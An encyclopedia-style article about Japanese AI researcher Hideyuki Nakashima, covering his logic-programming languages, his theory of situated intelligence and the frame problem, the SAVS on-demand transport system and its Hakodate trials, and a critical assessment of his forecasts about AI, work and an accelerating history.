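# Hideyuki Nakashima on AI and Society in Japan, and the JSAI Ethical Guidelines

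## Who is Hideyuki Nakashima, and what does he mean by intelligence?

Hideyuki Nakashima (中島秀之, born 1952) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher. He began in the late 1970s by working on programming languages for representing knowledge. From 2004 to 2016 he was president of Future University Hakodate, a public university in northern Japan. He has lectured widely on how AI will affect society, and proposed replacing Hakodate's fixed bus routes with shared vehicles sent on demand. He is a fellow and former board member of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), whose board approved ethical guidelines for its members in February 2017. His public views are based on a theory of intelligence in which an animal or a program can act well on very little information by relying partly on its surroundings.

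### Career

Nakashima entered the University of Tokyo in 1971 and stayed for twelve years, studying mathematical engineering and then computer science under Eiiti Wada. In 1978 he went on exchange to the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his teachers were Carl Hewitt, a pioneer of languages that reason from goals, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

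As a graduate student he also helped to found AIUEO, a private study group that he named after the five Japanese vowels. The group translated foreign books on AI, and two of its members, Hitoshi Matsubara and Koichi Hori, later became presidents of JSAI. Nakashima's accounts of its founding differ. The career list in his January 2016 slides, *True AI as the Vanguard of IT*, gives 1979 and five founders, while his *AIの歴史概観* (An Overview of the History of AI), from September 2016, gives 1977 and four. Hidetoshi Shirai, who wrote up a 2017 lecture by Nakashima for Chukyo University (中京大学), counts himself as one of five founders.

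After his doctorate in 1983, Nakashima joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a research institute of the trade ministry. He spent the summer of 1985 at Syracuse University with Alan Robinson, whose rule of inference underlies logic programming, and went to Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) in 1989. From about 2000 he directed the Cyber Assist Research Center at the laboratory's successor institute. The center tried to anchor the digital world in the physical one, and he told the audience at Chukyo that it came ten years too early. He then went to Hakodate, and in 2016 he became a specially appointed professor of AI at the University of Tokyo, a post he still held in February 2017.

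By the end of 2018 he was president of Sapporo City University, which teaches design and nursing. The magazine Recruit College Management (リクルート カレッジマネジメント, 2018) reported that his arrival had prompted the university to start acting on an idea from its first president's time, to join the two subjects through information technology.

Nakashima jokes that he changes fields every ten years because he gets bored easily. He lists logic programming (1978), situation theory (1988), multi-agent systems (1990), ubiquitous computing (2000) and, later, design, though these fields overlap.

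### From Prolog to Gaea

Most programs list steps for the computer to carry out. In logic programming the programmer writes down facts and rules instead, and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, and a complete Prolog program can be two lines long:

```
bird(sparrow).
flies(X) :- bird(X).
```

The first line means that a sparrow is a bird. The second is a rule that X flies if X is a bird. Given the question `flies(sparrow)`, Prolog matches it to the rule, replaces X with "sparrow", finds `bird(sparrow)` in the first line and returns yes.

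The logician Robert Kowalski (1982) recorded in May of that year that the Japanese government's Fifth Generation computer project had chosen logic programming for its core language, aiming to run such programs on highly parallel machines. According to Shirai's profile, Nakashima's doctoral work influenced the project. The choice of logic programming was public a year before he finished the doctorate, so any influence he had on that choice came from his earlier programs. By then he had written a version of Prolog on top of the older language Lisp (the first such version anywhere, by his account) and shown it at MIT.

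His thesis language was Prolog/KR, where KR stands for "knowledge representation". Its manual, *Prolog/KR Version C-15*, describes a system for AI programs with knowledge built into them. *Prolog/KR as a Knowledge Representation Language* (Nakashima, 1984), which won a prize from the Information Processing Society of Japan, explains what he added to Prolog. Minsky had proposed in 1974 that people store knowledge in "frames", bundles of expectations about a kind of thing. Languages built on frames could express such bundles but were weak at describing procedures, and Prolog had the opposite fault. Nakashima kept Prolog as the base and added multiple worlds, each holding the facts and rules that belong to one concept. Worlds form a hierarchy, so a "penguin" world placed under a "bird" world inherits whatever holds of birds.

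The two-line program would wrongly conclude that penguins fly once someone added the fact that a penguin is a bird. *Commonsense Reasoning with the Multiple World Mechanism* (Nakashima, 1987) addresses rules with exceptions, using Uranus, a later language of his. Logicians had tried to handle exceptions with non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case that these logics handled badly. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a person. The logic allows the expected outcome, but it equally allows one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and it has no way to rank the two. Nakashima argued that commonsense rules need an order of priority and that the arrangement of worlds supplies one. For example, the rule in the penguin world takes priority over the rule in the bird world.

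In Uranus the programmer arranged the worlds to represent concepts or moments in time, whereas a program in Gaea, the language of the 1990s, rearranges its own rules as circumstances change. The clearest account is in *Team GAMMA* by his colleague Itsuki Noda, who used Gaea to program players for simulated soccer. Definitions are stored in "cells", and each running process looks them up in its own list of cells, which any process can change at any time. In Noda's player, one process only sends commands, at most one every tenth of a second, while another monitors the field and changes the first one's list. It puts in the "shoot" cell if the ball is within 2 units and the goal within 10, "dribble" if only the ball is near, and "chase" otherwise. The first process repeatedly calls the same instruction, `cycle(top)`, whose meaning depends on the cell in place. When another player blocks the way,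 an "avoid" cell shifts the target by 60 degrees once and then removes itself. Noda concluded from writing the players that Gaea suits complex agents, but he did not compare it with other languages.

### Four o'clock in Japan

The swapping of cells is a programmer's version of an idea that Nakashima studied at Stanford. Situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry set out in 1983, treats information as something that holds in a particular situation, and writes *s* ⊨ σ for "situation *s* supports the item of information σ". Nakashima's example needs two lines:

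- Japan ⊨ ⟨⟨time, 4:00⟩⟩
- World ⊨ ⟨⟨time, 4:00, JST⟩⟩

Nakashima uses "situatedness" (状況依存性) to mean dependence on surroundings. Inside Japan, "it is 4:00" is a complete statement, but when the situation is the whole world, the speaker must add "Japan Standard Time". The larger the situation, the more a statement has to spell out. A kitchen clock is also situated, because nothing inside it represents a time zone, yet it works until someone carries it abroad.

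Reasoning can rely on the surroundings in the same way. A go player doesn't need to hold the whole position in memory, because they can look at the board. Nakashima borrows a favourite example of Perry's, the mousetrap. It works without measuring the mouse, because mice are a certain size and like cheese.

### Solving the frame problem, or avoiding it

Nakashima uses situatedness mainly to address the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discovered in the early years of AI. A program that plans from a written description of the world needs rules for what each action changes and far more rules for what it leaves unchanged, such as the color of the wall when a cup is moved. Both the description and the reasoning over it grow explosively. Later work showed that the problem was harder still, because even a single rule has more exceptions than anyone can write down, and an action's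 side effects have no natural end. At Chukyo, Nakashima illustrated this with a robot that has to carry a work of art outside when a bomb is attached to it. The robot must notice that the bomb will come along too, without wasting time on the endless list of things that will stay as they are.

Nakashima (2012), in *Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt*, wrote that a full solution would require a program to infer every effect of an action correctly in every case, while keeping both its descriptions and its reasoning within a fixed bound. He considers this impossible for people as well as machines, because neither has complete information or unlimited time. People seem untroubled because they confine their thinking to what daily life requires, but he argues that they also fail when given a sufficiently artificial puzzle.

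Living things instead leave part of the job to the environment. Nakashima (2013) collected examples in *Disembodied Intelligence*. Herbert Simon's ant follows a simple rule, going wherever the walking is easy, and its path is complicated because the ground is. A newly hatched goose takes the first moving thing it sees for its mother, so its genes don't need to encode what a goose looks like. The tick, in an older example from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, responds to four signals. It climbs towards light, drops when it smells the butyric acid that mammals give off, starts again if it has landed on something cold, and otherwise feels its way to a patch with little hair.

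According to Shirai's report of the 2017 lecture, Nakashima called for AI that can solve the frame problem by letting the situation compute. That is incompatible with what he wrote in 2013, that such a system works in a way that keeps the problem from appearing. The 2013 wording is the better guide to his view because it is his own text and fits his argument that the problem has no solution. The 2017 phrase is a reporter's parenthetical summary, and the same report says elsewhere that people only appear to solve the problem.

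Avoidance also has drawbacks, as his examples show. The goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, and a male stickleback, which drives rivals from its territory, will attack a piece of wood with its lower half painted red. Nakashima accepts this and suggests that people's predictable irrationalities are similar failures, caused by using good shortcuts in the wrong surroundings. He partly concedes a further problem, which is that something has to choose the four signals in the first place. Evolution did this for the tick, and Noda did it for the soccer players when he decided that distance to the ball mattered and wrote in the number 2. Nakashima grants that a robot could imitate the tick, but says that it would lack the "design" of what to notice, and he knows of no way to get such a design except by something like evolution. What is relevant is therefore settled in the agent's history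 rather than at the moment of action. This lets the agent act with little computation, but it does little for an engineer whose robot must enter a house that nobody planned for.

Nakashima also does not think that intelligence can rely on the environment for everything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that explicit models of the world only hinder simple robots, and he built machines from layers of direct reactions. Nakashima admires the approach but thinks it goes too far and will produce nothing beyond insect-level intelligence, because human intelligence depends on thinking in language, and language consists of symbols.

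### *The Story of Intelligence*

Future University Hakodate's press published his book 知能の物語 (*The Story of Intelligence*) in 2015, though one of his slides misdates it to 2005. The book defines intelligence as the ability to deal appropriately with a situation in which information is insufficient. On this view, sorting a list or factoring a number needs no intelligence, however long it takes, because a known procedure guarantees the answer. Go needs intelligence even though everything is visible on the board, because no player has time to work it all out, and Nakashima counts a shortage of time or memory as equivalent to a shortage of information. He grants some intelligence even to bacteria. His definition also explains why AI never seems to have been achieved. AI is the part of information technology that deals with problems nobody has a procedure for, and once a technique works, as with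 machines that read postcodes, people stop calling it AI.

In lectures in 2016 and 2017, Nakashima described the history of AI as three answers to the question of what intelligence essentially is. The field's founders thought it was the manipulation of symbols. Researchers on neural networks and image recognition thought it was the recognition of patterns, by which a mind divides the world into usable categories. The third answer, his own, is interaction with the environment. He ordered the answers more by merit than by date. Deep learning, the method of many-layered neural networks behind the AI boom of the 2010s, belongs to the second answer in his scheme, although it flourished twenty years after Brooks's robots.

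Koiti Hashida (2016) reviewed the book for the bulletin of the Japanese Cognitive Science Society. He was already familiar with its argument, having published a paper with Matsubara in 1989 on why the frame problem cannot be solved. Nakashima cites that paper for this point.

The most disputable part of Nakashima's theory concerns language. He holds that Japanese describes a scene from inside, with an insect's-eye view, and English from above, with a bird's-eye view. His main example is the opening of Yasunari Kawabata's novel *Snow Country*. In Edward Seidensticker's translation, "The train came out of the long tunnel into the snow country", the reader watches from outside. The Japanese sentence doesn't mention a train, and the reader is on board. Similarly, a lost English speaker asks "Where am I?", while a Japanese speaker asks "Where is here?" Nakashima concludes that Japanese speakers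 say as much as a listener who shares the situation needs, so the language is not vague.

This is attractive as an observation about style, but Nakashima rests larger claims on it. He accepts that languages divide up concepts differently, and also part of the stronger thesis that language determines thought. He hypothesises that the two viewpoints carry over into research. On this hypothesis, Western researchers model groups of programs on human organisations, with their conflicts and bargaining, while Japanese researchers model them on the cooperation of ants and bees. He sees AI's turn towards environment and society as Eastern, and as an opportunity for Japan.

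A sentence from a novel and one translator's choice are not enough to show that Japanese and English speakers think differently, which would take experiments on speakers. Nakashima's best example weakens his case, because English speakers say "it's four o'clock" without a time zone just as Japanese speakers do. He also relies on Western thinkers for the supposedly Eastern view: Uexküll, Brooks, Barwise and Perry, the American psychologist James Gibson, and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

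### What he thought AI lacked

Nakashima criticized AI in 2016 and 2017, just before Google researchers published the network design behind today's language models, the transformer, in June 2017. Some of his criticisms hold up better today than others.

One of Nakashima's points was that even excellent systems solve only the problems people set them. This is no longer true as he stated it. The software agents of 2026 divide a broad assignment into problems they define themselves, choose which to work on, and drop approaches that fail. They also propose research questions when asked. His point still applies to the broad assignment itself, which people usually supply.

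He also said that no system could learn about its own knowledge and reasoning. The book gives an example from go. When a group of stones is doomed, a strong player finds a way to profit from its death. Nakashima ranked this kind of recovery from failure among the hardest things a mind does. AI systems have since largely gained this ability. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how its model R1, trained mainly by rewards for correct final answers, learned to stop partway, recheck its steps and try another approach. Reasoning models now do this routinely.

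The third criticism led to his own research programme. He said deep learning works from the bottom up, from input to label. This makes it prone to overfitting (learning accidental features of the training examples) and easy to fool with doctored images that no person would misread. Human perception runs mainly from the top down. People see what they expect, and their senses only trigger or correct the expectation. He proposed combining the two directions in a "predictive intelligence" (予測知能, later 予期知能), inspired by the six-layered structure of the cerebral cortex. He offered little evidence. He repeated a claim from the researcher Takashi Ikegami that 93% of the information the brain processes is top-down, and he gave no experiment to show that prediction would fix either problem with deep learning.

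Prediction did turn out to be central to AI, but not in the sense Nakashima meant, which was expectation guiding vision. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, and the text it has already produced affects what it produces next. Researchers can still construct inputs that mislead both image and language models.

A smaller suggestion by Nakashima has held up better. In September 2016 he proposed, in a single line marked as his private idea, that deep learning should reach a conclusion by association and logic should then check it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, works in much the same way. A neural network proposes steps, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them.

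His broadest complaint was that AI was an "independent intelligence", cut off from its surroundings. Today's coding agents fit his theory better than the systems he criticised, because they let the environment compute. To check whether a program works, an agent runs it and reads the error message rather than simulating it internally.

Common sense is a harder test for his view. In 2013 he concluded that knowledge without a body is inconceivable, and gave the medical program MYCIN as a cautionary example. He had heard that it never went into use partly because it prescribed injections freely to children, without knowing that they hurt. He wrote that adding such facts one at a time leads back to the frame problem. Language models learned those facts in bulk from text. Utimula (2026), in *LOGOS-CA*, notes that models trained only on text score highly on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test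 in which choosing what a pronoun refers to takes everyday knowledge, and infers that human language describes a significant portion of the world. Nakashima could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models rely on the writers' embodiment without having their own. He could add that working out a pronoun is not the same as carrying a work of art out of a building with a bomb attached. Both replies are fair, but in making them he would give up the claim that a program must have a body of its own before it can know that injections hurt.

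## How was Nakashima's on-demand transport system for Hakodate meant to work, and did it?

In *スマートシティはこだて* (Smart City Hakodate), Nakashima, Shiraishi and colleagues (2011) proposed that a central computer system should control Hakodate's public transport. The plan became the Smart Access Vehicle Service (SAVS). Every bus and taxi in the city would join a single fleet with no fixed routes or timetables, and passengers going in similar directions would share a vehicle.

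Nakashima wanted to break a vicious circle in provincial cities. As people switch to cars, bus companies lose passengers and cut services, and the poorer service drives away more passengers. Meanwhile, older people who give up their driving licences need public transport more. He wanted an on-demand service that covered a whole city. The many services he knew of around the world all ran in remote areas or on the edges of cities.

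### From request to ride

Nakashima, in *IT が可能にする新しい社会サービスのデザイン* (Designing New Social Services Made Possible by IT), the final report on a project he led from 2012 to 2015, described how the system assigns a passenger to a vehicle. The passenger marks on a phone map where to get on and off, and can add a deadline for arriving. The computer keeps a list of every vehicle's coming stops and a table of driving times between points in the city, calculated for empty roads. It then tries putting the new pickup and drop-off at every possible place in each vehicle's list, and works out a cost for each option:

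cost = time until the new passenger arrives + total delay to the stops already on the list

Each vehicle "bids" its cheapest option, and the lowest bid wins. A vehicle can't bid if the detour would make anyone miss a deadline. The system refuses the request if no vehicle can meet the passenger's deadline, or if walking would be quicker.

Suppose one van could deliver the new passenger in 12 minutes but would reach two existing stops 3 minutes late each, for a total of 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 minutes. An empty van further away could deliver the passenger in 16 minutes without delaying anyone, so the system sends that one. The new passenger arrives 4 minutes later so that the first van's passengers aren't delayed. There are 15 ways to add a pickup and a later drop-off to the route of a vehicle with four stops left, so with 1,000 such vehicles the system has to compare 15,000 options for each request.

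The system then sends the passenger a vehicle number and estimated times, and adds the stops to the map on the driver's tablet. The driver follows the order shown and presses a button whenever someone gets on or off.

This method finds a good assignment quickly, but not always the best one. The system never moves an assigned passenger to another vehicle or reorders the stops already on a list. The rule also gives less protection to passengers who set no deadline. It counts the delay from a detour against an assignment, but it doesn't limit how many detours these passengers may face.

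### Simulating the whole city

Nakashima's January 2016 slides give results for all of Hakodate. He assumed that half of the city's 300,000 people would make one return trip a day, or 300,000 single trips in total, in 12-seat vehicles. The last column below shows those trips divided by the number of vehicles.

| Vehicles | Average wait (minutes) | Average ride (minutes) | Trips per vehicle per day |
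|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 35 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 23 | 300 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 18 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 15 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 12 | 100 |

Nakashima judged that 1,500 vehicles would be enough. If the trips are spread evenly over 12 hours, as in his project report, each vehicle picks up a passenger about every three and a half minutes and carries five people on average. A 12-seat vehicle could do that, but real trips bunch together in the morning and late afternoon.

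The project report describes a companion simulation with three-seat taxis, in which requests came at random times within one hour. Each request was for one person travelling between two random places, and the taxis moved at a constant 34.2 km/h. Nakashima considered the random places a worst case, because real passengers cluster at stations and tourist sights, where a dispatcher can send vehicles in advance. But spreading the requests evenly over the hour makes the system look better than it would be in practice.

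Neither simulation includes the cost of the service or the supply of drivers. Running 1,500 vehicles for 12 hours a day takes 18,000 hours of driving, or 2,250 eight-hour shifts. Hakodate had about 1,000 buses and taxis at the time.

With three-seat taxis, the city needed 700 vehicles for its existing demand and 3,000 for the 300,000 trips. Nakashima thought 3,000 was realistic because they would replace private cars. The results also showed that convenience conflicted with economy. With 3,000 taxis, a passenger shared the ride with 1.7 other people on average, but with 5,000 the figure fell to 0.16, which made the system an ordinary taxi service without the sharing that was supposed to make it efficient.

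### Why a few vehicles are not enough

The case for SAVS in cities goes back to simulations by Itsuki Noda, the colleague who had programmed soccer players in Gaea. In *Evaluation of Usability of Dial-a-Ride Systems by Social Simulation* (2003), Noda, Ohta and colleagues, including Nakashima, compared on-demand buses with fixed-route buses. Around the same time, Hirata, Noda and colleagues repeated the comparison for cities of different sizes in *シミュレーションによるデマンドバスにおける有用性の考察* (A Study by Simulation of the Usefulness of On-Demand Buses).

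Extra buses on a fixed route shorten the wait, but passengers still walk to the same stops. Extra on-demand vehicles also make it more likely that one is already nearby and heading the right way, so each passenger causes a smaller detour. Noda, Shinoda and colleagues, again including Nakashima, found in 2008 that if the number of passengers per bus stays the same, on-demand service improves faster than fixed routes as the system grows. With enough passengers, on-demand service was more convenient than fixed routes at the same profitability. It also did better in cities where trips converged on one centre, while fixed routes did better in cities with two centres.

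In his 2016 slides, Nakashima put the crossover at about 150 vehicles. He treated the number as provisional and called for surveys and field trials to establish it.

Transport specialists have usually recommended on-demand service for the opposite conditions. Fumihiko Suzuki (鈴木文彦), in *地方におけるオンデマンド交通の可能性と課題* (Possibilities and Problems of On-Demand Transport in the Regions), presented it as a solution for places with too few passengers for a timetabled bus. Fukumoto, in *A Feasibility Analysis of Introduction of Small Capacity Public Transport System*, found that small vehicles could cut costs in rural Japan, but that above a certain number of passengers the extra vehicles might raise the total cost.

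The two positions are compatible, because Noda's result depends on adding vehicles as passengers increase. Nakashima's team also tested a fixed budget by replacing some of the 890 daily runs made by Hakodate's bus company with on-demand runs, keeping the total the same. With 300 or 3,000 requests a day, the change helped passengers. With 10,000, the best mix was about 60% on-demand, because fixed routes carried crowds more efficiently. With 30,000, an on-demand ride took about as long as walking. A city that wants SAVS to beat its buses at high demand therefore has to pay for a much larger fleet.

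### Crossing the valley

A city can't easily get past the threshold through small trials. If it converts a few buses, the remaining routes run less often, while the converted vehicles are too few to serve scattered passengers well. Average service gets worse before it gets better, which Nakashima called the "U-shaped development problem". He argued that market forces alone would not get a city through this decline. He also noted that single-vehicle trials in urban areas had failed.

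He proposed to solve this by not mixing the two systems. The city would put tablets in all its buses and taxis and use the SAVS software to run them as before, with buses on their usual routes. On a chosen day it would switch the whole fleet to on-demand service, and it could switch back the next morning. The equipment was cheap because the system needed only a central computer, phones, tablets and the mobile network.

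This would make the technical change easy to reverse, but a one-day switch is too short to test the larger simulation's assumption that families would sell their cars. Nakashima acknowledged that people who catch the same bus every morning feel uneasy without a timetable, even if the new service is quicker.

Another of the team's simulations casts doubt on whether service in Hakodate would have to get worse before it got better. Using an estimate of 2,326 real trips a day, the team found that service improved as on-demand vehicles replaced more of the buses, and concluded that the change could be fairly smooth. But for the whole-city simulation, the same report gives a figure of about 60,000 bus and taxi passengers a day. The team did not reconcile the two figures. If the larger one is closer to the truth, replacing buses without adding vehicles would lead to the overcrowding seen in the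 fixed-budget test.

Japanese law was a more immediate obstacle because it separated buses from taxis, so nobody could run a regular service that combined them. Hakodate's transport committee also dealt with the two in separate groups, so the team had nowhere to propose merging them. Taxi companies asked whether competition between them would disappear. Some women did not want to share a small car with drunk men, and some passengers got off far from home so that strangers would not learn where they lived.

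### The Hakodate trials, 2013 to 2015

The team got around the law by chartering vehicles and carrying passengers free. In October 2013 it tested the system with five vehicles and just under 40 people. Communications failed on the first day, and the researchers spent nearly all of that day debugging. On 27 April 2014, 16 vehicles made 58 trips for people attending a conference on service research. From 30 May to 2 June 2015 the team served JSAI's annual conference, and 211 people booked 523 completed trips. Nakashima's report gives the size of that fleet as 30 vehicles in one passage and 20 in another.

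The software took requests and dispatched vehicles without a human operator. The team believed it was the first to do this in real time with more than one vehicle. But the trials tested only whether the software worked and whether people could use it, not whether SAVS moved passengers more efficiently than buses and taxis. Even the largest fleet was far below the threshold of 150 vehicles.

After the 2015 rides the team asked passengers whether they would have paid. It fitted their answers to a formula in which a higher value of *U* means a greater willingness to use the service:

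*U* = 5.63 − 0.00888 × fare in yen − 0.0882 × wait in minutes

The share of passengers willing to ride is then 1/(1 + e^−*U*). With a ten-minute wait, the formula predicts that 89% would ride at ¥300 and 58% at ¥500. An extra minute of waiting deters people about as much as an extra ¥10. Of the respondents who owned cars, 29% said they would like to give them up if their home town had a similar service at a flat rate below the cost of keeping a car. The respondents were conference visitors who had just had a free ride, so their answers are weak evidence about what Hakodate residents would do.

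### Mirai Share

Researchers from the project set up a company, Mirai Share (未来シェア), to sell SAVS. Its March 2022 slides, *スマートモビリティへの取り組み* (Our Work on Smart Mobility), give its founding date as 21 July 2016 and list Nakashima as chairman and Noda as a director. The company's April 2025 profile still lists Nakashima as chairman, so he has an interest in how people judge the system.

In a proposal to the transport ministry, Mirai Share said SAVS could direct tens to hundreds of vehicles in real time. Its example, from the western Japanese port of Sakaiminato, used only about ten large taxis, which carried several dozen foreign cruise passengers on two days in 2017. The environment ministry (環境省) also lists a 2018 trial of an "AI bus" in Yokohama with the phone company NTT Docomo. Mirai Share had six employees in 2021, according to the economy ministry's *はばたく中小企業・小規模事業者300社／商店街30選*, a collection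 of profiles of selected small businesses. The profile calls SAVS the world's first fully on-demand dispatch system using AI, but the collection showcases companies and does not assess their technology.

Iwata and Suzuki (岩田, 鈴木, 2019), researchers at Nakashima's former university, also simulated SAVS in southern Hiyama, a depopulated district near Hakodate, in *広域地方に向けたSAVSシミュレーション分析* (A Simulation Analysis of SAVS for Wide Rural Areas). In the simulation, passengers could share rides efficiently once the number of requests passed a certain level, but low demand and long distances remained problems.

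### Back in Hakodate

The most detailed evidence from outside the company comes from a paid trial in Hakodate's western district, which has steep, narrow streets and where 45% of the 10,061 residents were 65 or older. The city's public transport council (函館市地域公共交通協議会, 2025) ran the trial from 15 October 2024 to 11 February 2025 with Mirai Share's software and a local taxi company. Two vehicles, each taking up to three passengers, ran daily from 9:00 to 16:30, and the adult fare was ¥300.

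The vehicles carried 2,190 passengers in 120 days, or about nine per vehicle per day, compared with 200 in the simulation that convinced Nakashima. Use grew from about 9 passengers a day in October to 30 in February. Only 284 of the 1,979 bookings, or 14%, involved sharing a vehicle with another booking. Passengers made 85% of their bookings by telephone, so the service needed a call centre as well as the automatic system.

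The service cost ¥9.7 million in total, or about ¥4,440 per passenger, and fares covered 6.36% of that. The software fee alone was about ¥950 per passenger, more than three times the adult fare. Some of the money paid for publicity for the new service, and the software fee per passenger would fall if more people used it. The council still concluded that the finances were a serious problem.

Passengers liked the service. Of 148 survey responses, 82% described it as easy to use and none as difficult, and 98% of respondents said they would use it again. Many valued being collected at their door, especially in winter. The survey covered people who had chosen to ride. Some residents who had not used the service told the council that it did not go where they needed, such as the city hall and the main station. The council found that door-to-door vehicles could solve the district's problem with hills,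 and recommended higher fares and lower operating costs.

The council's plan for a second trial, which went to a meeting on 29 May 2026, cut the fleet to one dedicated vehicle and raised the adult fare to ¥500. Service would run in August and September 2026 and from December 2026 to February 2027. The area would extend to the city hall but exclude the main station, to avoid taking customers from ordinary taxis. The city would thus preserve the division between taxis and shared transport that SAVS was supposed to abolish.

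The rest of the network has not changed in the way Nakashima proposed. In fiscal 2025 Hakodate still had 98 bus routes, two tram lines and 14 taxi companies. Under the city's January 2024 transport plan, buses stay on the main routes, and on-demand vehicles are an option for local trips and for connections to those routes.

Other Japanese cities have made similar choices. Saitama city's transport council reported in *令和7年度西区AIデマンド交通実証実験について* (2026) (On the 2025 Trial of AI On-Demand Transport in Nishi Ward) that adding on-demand service cut the distance driven per passenger to about 70% of the fixed-route figure but roughly doubled the total cost, mainly because of software fees. The council did not identify the software as SAVS.

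Rikuzentakata, a small city on the north-east coast, planned to go further in its centre by suspending both of its community bus lines and using two nine-seat on-demand vans from October 2026, according to a local newspaper report, *公共交通の満足度向上へ ＡＩオンデマンド交通 エリア拡大、10月から実証運行* (菅野, 2026). Fixed routes would continue to serve the outskirts. An earlier on-demand trial had drawn only about seven passengers a day, though that was more than the community bus had carried.

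No city appears to have merged all its buses and taxis into one on-demand fleet. The evidence for Nakashima's main claim, that such a fleet would serve a whole city better than buses and taxis do now, still comes from simulation.

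## What does Nakashima expect AI to do to work and society?

Nakashima saw on-demand transport as one example of a wider change. In his January 2016 slides, he put it under the heading "new social systems that AI and IT make possible", after a list of uses for AI. One of those uses is "a society where people can live without jobs", with a note in brackets that AI would have taken the jobs.

On the same list he called AI an "Intelligence Amplifier", an idea that goes back to computer pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s. He expected AI to share work and cooperate with people, who would do the creative part, such as design. He also expected more flexible forms of company and society, and asked whether these might let people rethink capitalism and democracy. The other uses he listed were manufacturing, telephone and hotel reception, translation, self-driving vehicles and managing complex systems.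 He gave no dates or numbers for any of this.

### Atoms and molecules

In a University of Tokyo lecture that September, Nakashima addressed the claim that AI will take people's jobs. He compared a worker to an atom, with the worker's specialism as the nucleus and electrons around it that let the atom join others to form a molecule. He said AI is good at the individual atoms, meaning deep specialist knowledge, while people are good at forming molecules, which takes a broad view and an ability to design. He then asked whether schools were teaching only what AI does well.

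Shirai's report of the February 2017 lecture at Chukyo gives the fullest version of his position. Shirai, a friend from graduate school, was summarising, so the wording may not be Nakashima's. He reported that Nakashima said AI would change society for the better and help create one in which people could live without jobs. Self-driving vehicles, for example, would relieve people of work they need not do and give them more time for creative work. AI would serve as an "intelligence booster" and might even reform capitalism and democracy, much as smartphones had changed daily life. On the slides a year earlier, the reform of capitalism and democracy appeared only as a question.

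Nakashima ran his universities on similar lines. Future University Hakodate aimed to train people to use information science to design new social systems. At Sapporo City University, design and nursing students take joint classes in their first three years, and teachers from both faculties teach each class together. In 2018 he told Recruit College Management that a university with two dissimilar parts was more likely to produce something better than a uniform one.

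His division of labour fitted the AI of 2016, when the program that beat the world's best go players could only play go, but it fits language models poorly. A single model now writes software, translates and answers questions in medicine and law, so breadth no longer separates people from machines, and design does not clearly separate them either. Nakashima took his idea of design from Herbert Simon, who held that anyone who works out how to turn an existing situation into a preferred one is designing. By that definition, software agents design things every day. People still decide which situations they prefer, but that is a smaller role than the one Nakashima gave them, and it may not occupy many of them.

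His own transport system already reversed the roles, with software planning the route and a person following it.

### Societies that get shorter

Nakashima based these expectations on a theory of history. He divided the past into a series of societies, each of which learned to control something new and lasted for less time than the one before. He titled the sequence "accelerating history (Society 5.0)", borrowing the Japanese government's name for the society it hopes to build with AI. Shirai doubted the lengths given for the first two societies and put his own figures in brackets with question marks.

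| Society | What people learn to control | Length according to Nakashima | Shirai's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | | millions of years | tens of thousands? |
| Farming | matter | tens of thousands of years | thousands? |
| Industrial | energy | hundreds of years | |
| Information | information | decades | |
| Human | | none given | |

The last stage, "human society", is about values, stories and services, and in January 2016 Nakashima also listed AI under it. According to Shirai, he said in 2017 that this society would arrive in a few years and that history would then reach a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where some quantity becomes infinite. The slides show the singularity at the end of the sequence but give no date for it.

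A little arithmetic shows where the idea comes from. Suppose that the societies last 30,000, 3,000, 300 and 30 years, which fits Shirai's corrected lengths. Each is a tenth as long as the last, so the next ones would last 3 years, then 0.3, then 0.03, and so on. The whole endless series adds up to

3 + 0.3 + 0.03 + … = 3⅓ years

Infinitely many kinds of society would therefore follow within three years and four months of the end of the information society. Nakashima illustrated this with the curve *y* = 1/*x*, flipped so that it rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date.

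The result depends heavily on the rough lengths of the periods. In Nakashima's figures, the first two steps each shorten the period about a hundredfold, and the third only tenfold. Human society lasts three years if the next step is tenfold, and less than four months if it is a hundredfold.

The last length is a worse problem because the information society has not ended, so "decades" is only how long it has lasted so far. An unfinished period will usually look short beside finished ones, whether or not history is accelerating. People also know the recent past in more detail and tend to divide it more finely. Four periods chosen in hindsight and measured this loosely cannot support a forecast.

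Nakashima used two equations to support the order of the stages. He connected matter with energy through Einstein's *E* = *mc*², and energy with information through Claude Shannon's formula *C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*). Shannon's formula gives the most information that a channel of bandwidth *W* can carry per second when the signal has power *S* and the noise has power *N*. Nakashima said that the links run only one way, from matter to energy to information. But Einstein's equation works in both directions, since physicists make particles out of energy. Shannon's formula doesn't describe energy turning into anything, and neither equation has any bearing on how long a society lasts.

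He also described progress, more plausibly, as a chain of S-shaped curves. Each technology starts slowly, grows fast and levels off, and then another takes over. If each curve multiplies the previous level by the same amount over the same time, the chain as a whole grows exponentially. Exponential growth never becomes infinite on any date, so there is no mathematical singularity. The chain also lasts only as long as people or machines keep inventing the next technology.

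The sequence is more useful as a description of how people move between kinds of work. As machines took over farming and then manufacturing, people moved into other work, and Nakashima expected them to move next into work on values and services. This is a reason to expect new jobs, but it does not explain why people could live without any.

### Machines that surpass people

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a second meaning of "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves. In January 2016 Nakashima said this idea had two premises: that computers would exceed the brain's processing power, and that someone would create a program cleverer than a person, which would write a cleverer one, and so on. By September he was calling them the premises of "people who are afraid". In both lectures he showed a diagram that compared computers,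 improving at the pace of Moore's law, to human thinking with and without education. He seems to have meant that education could affect whether or when machines overtake people, but he gave no answer in the slides.

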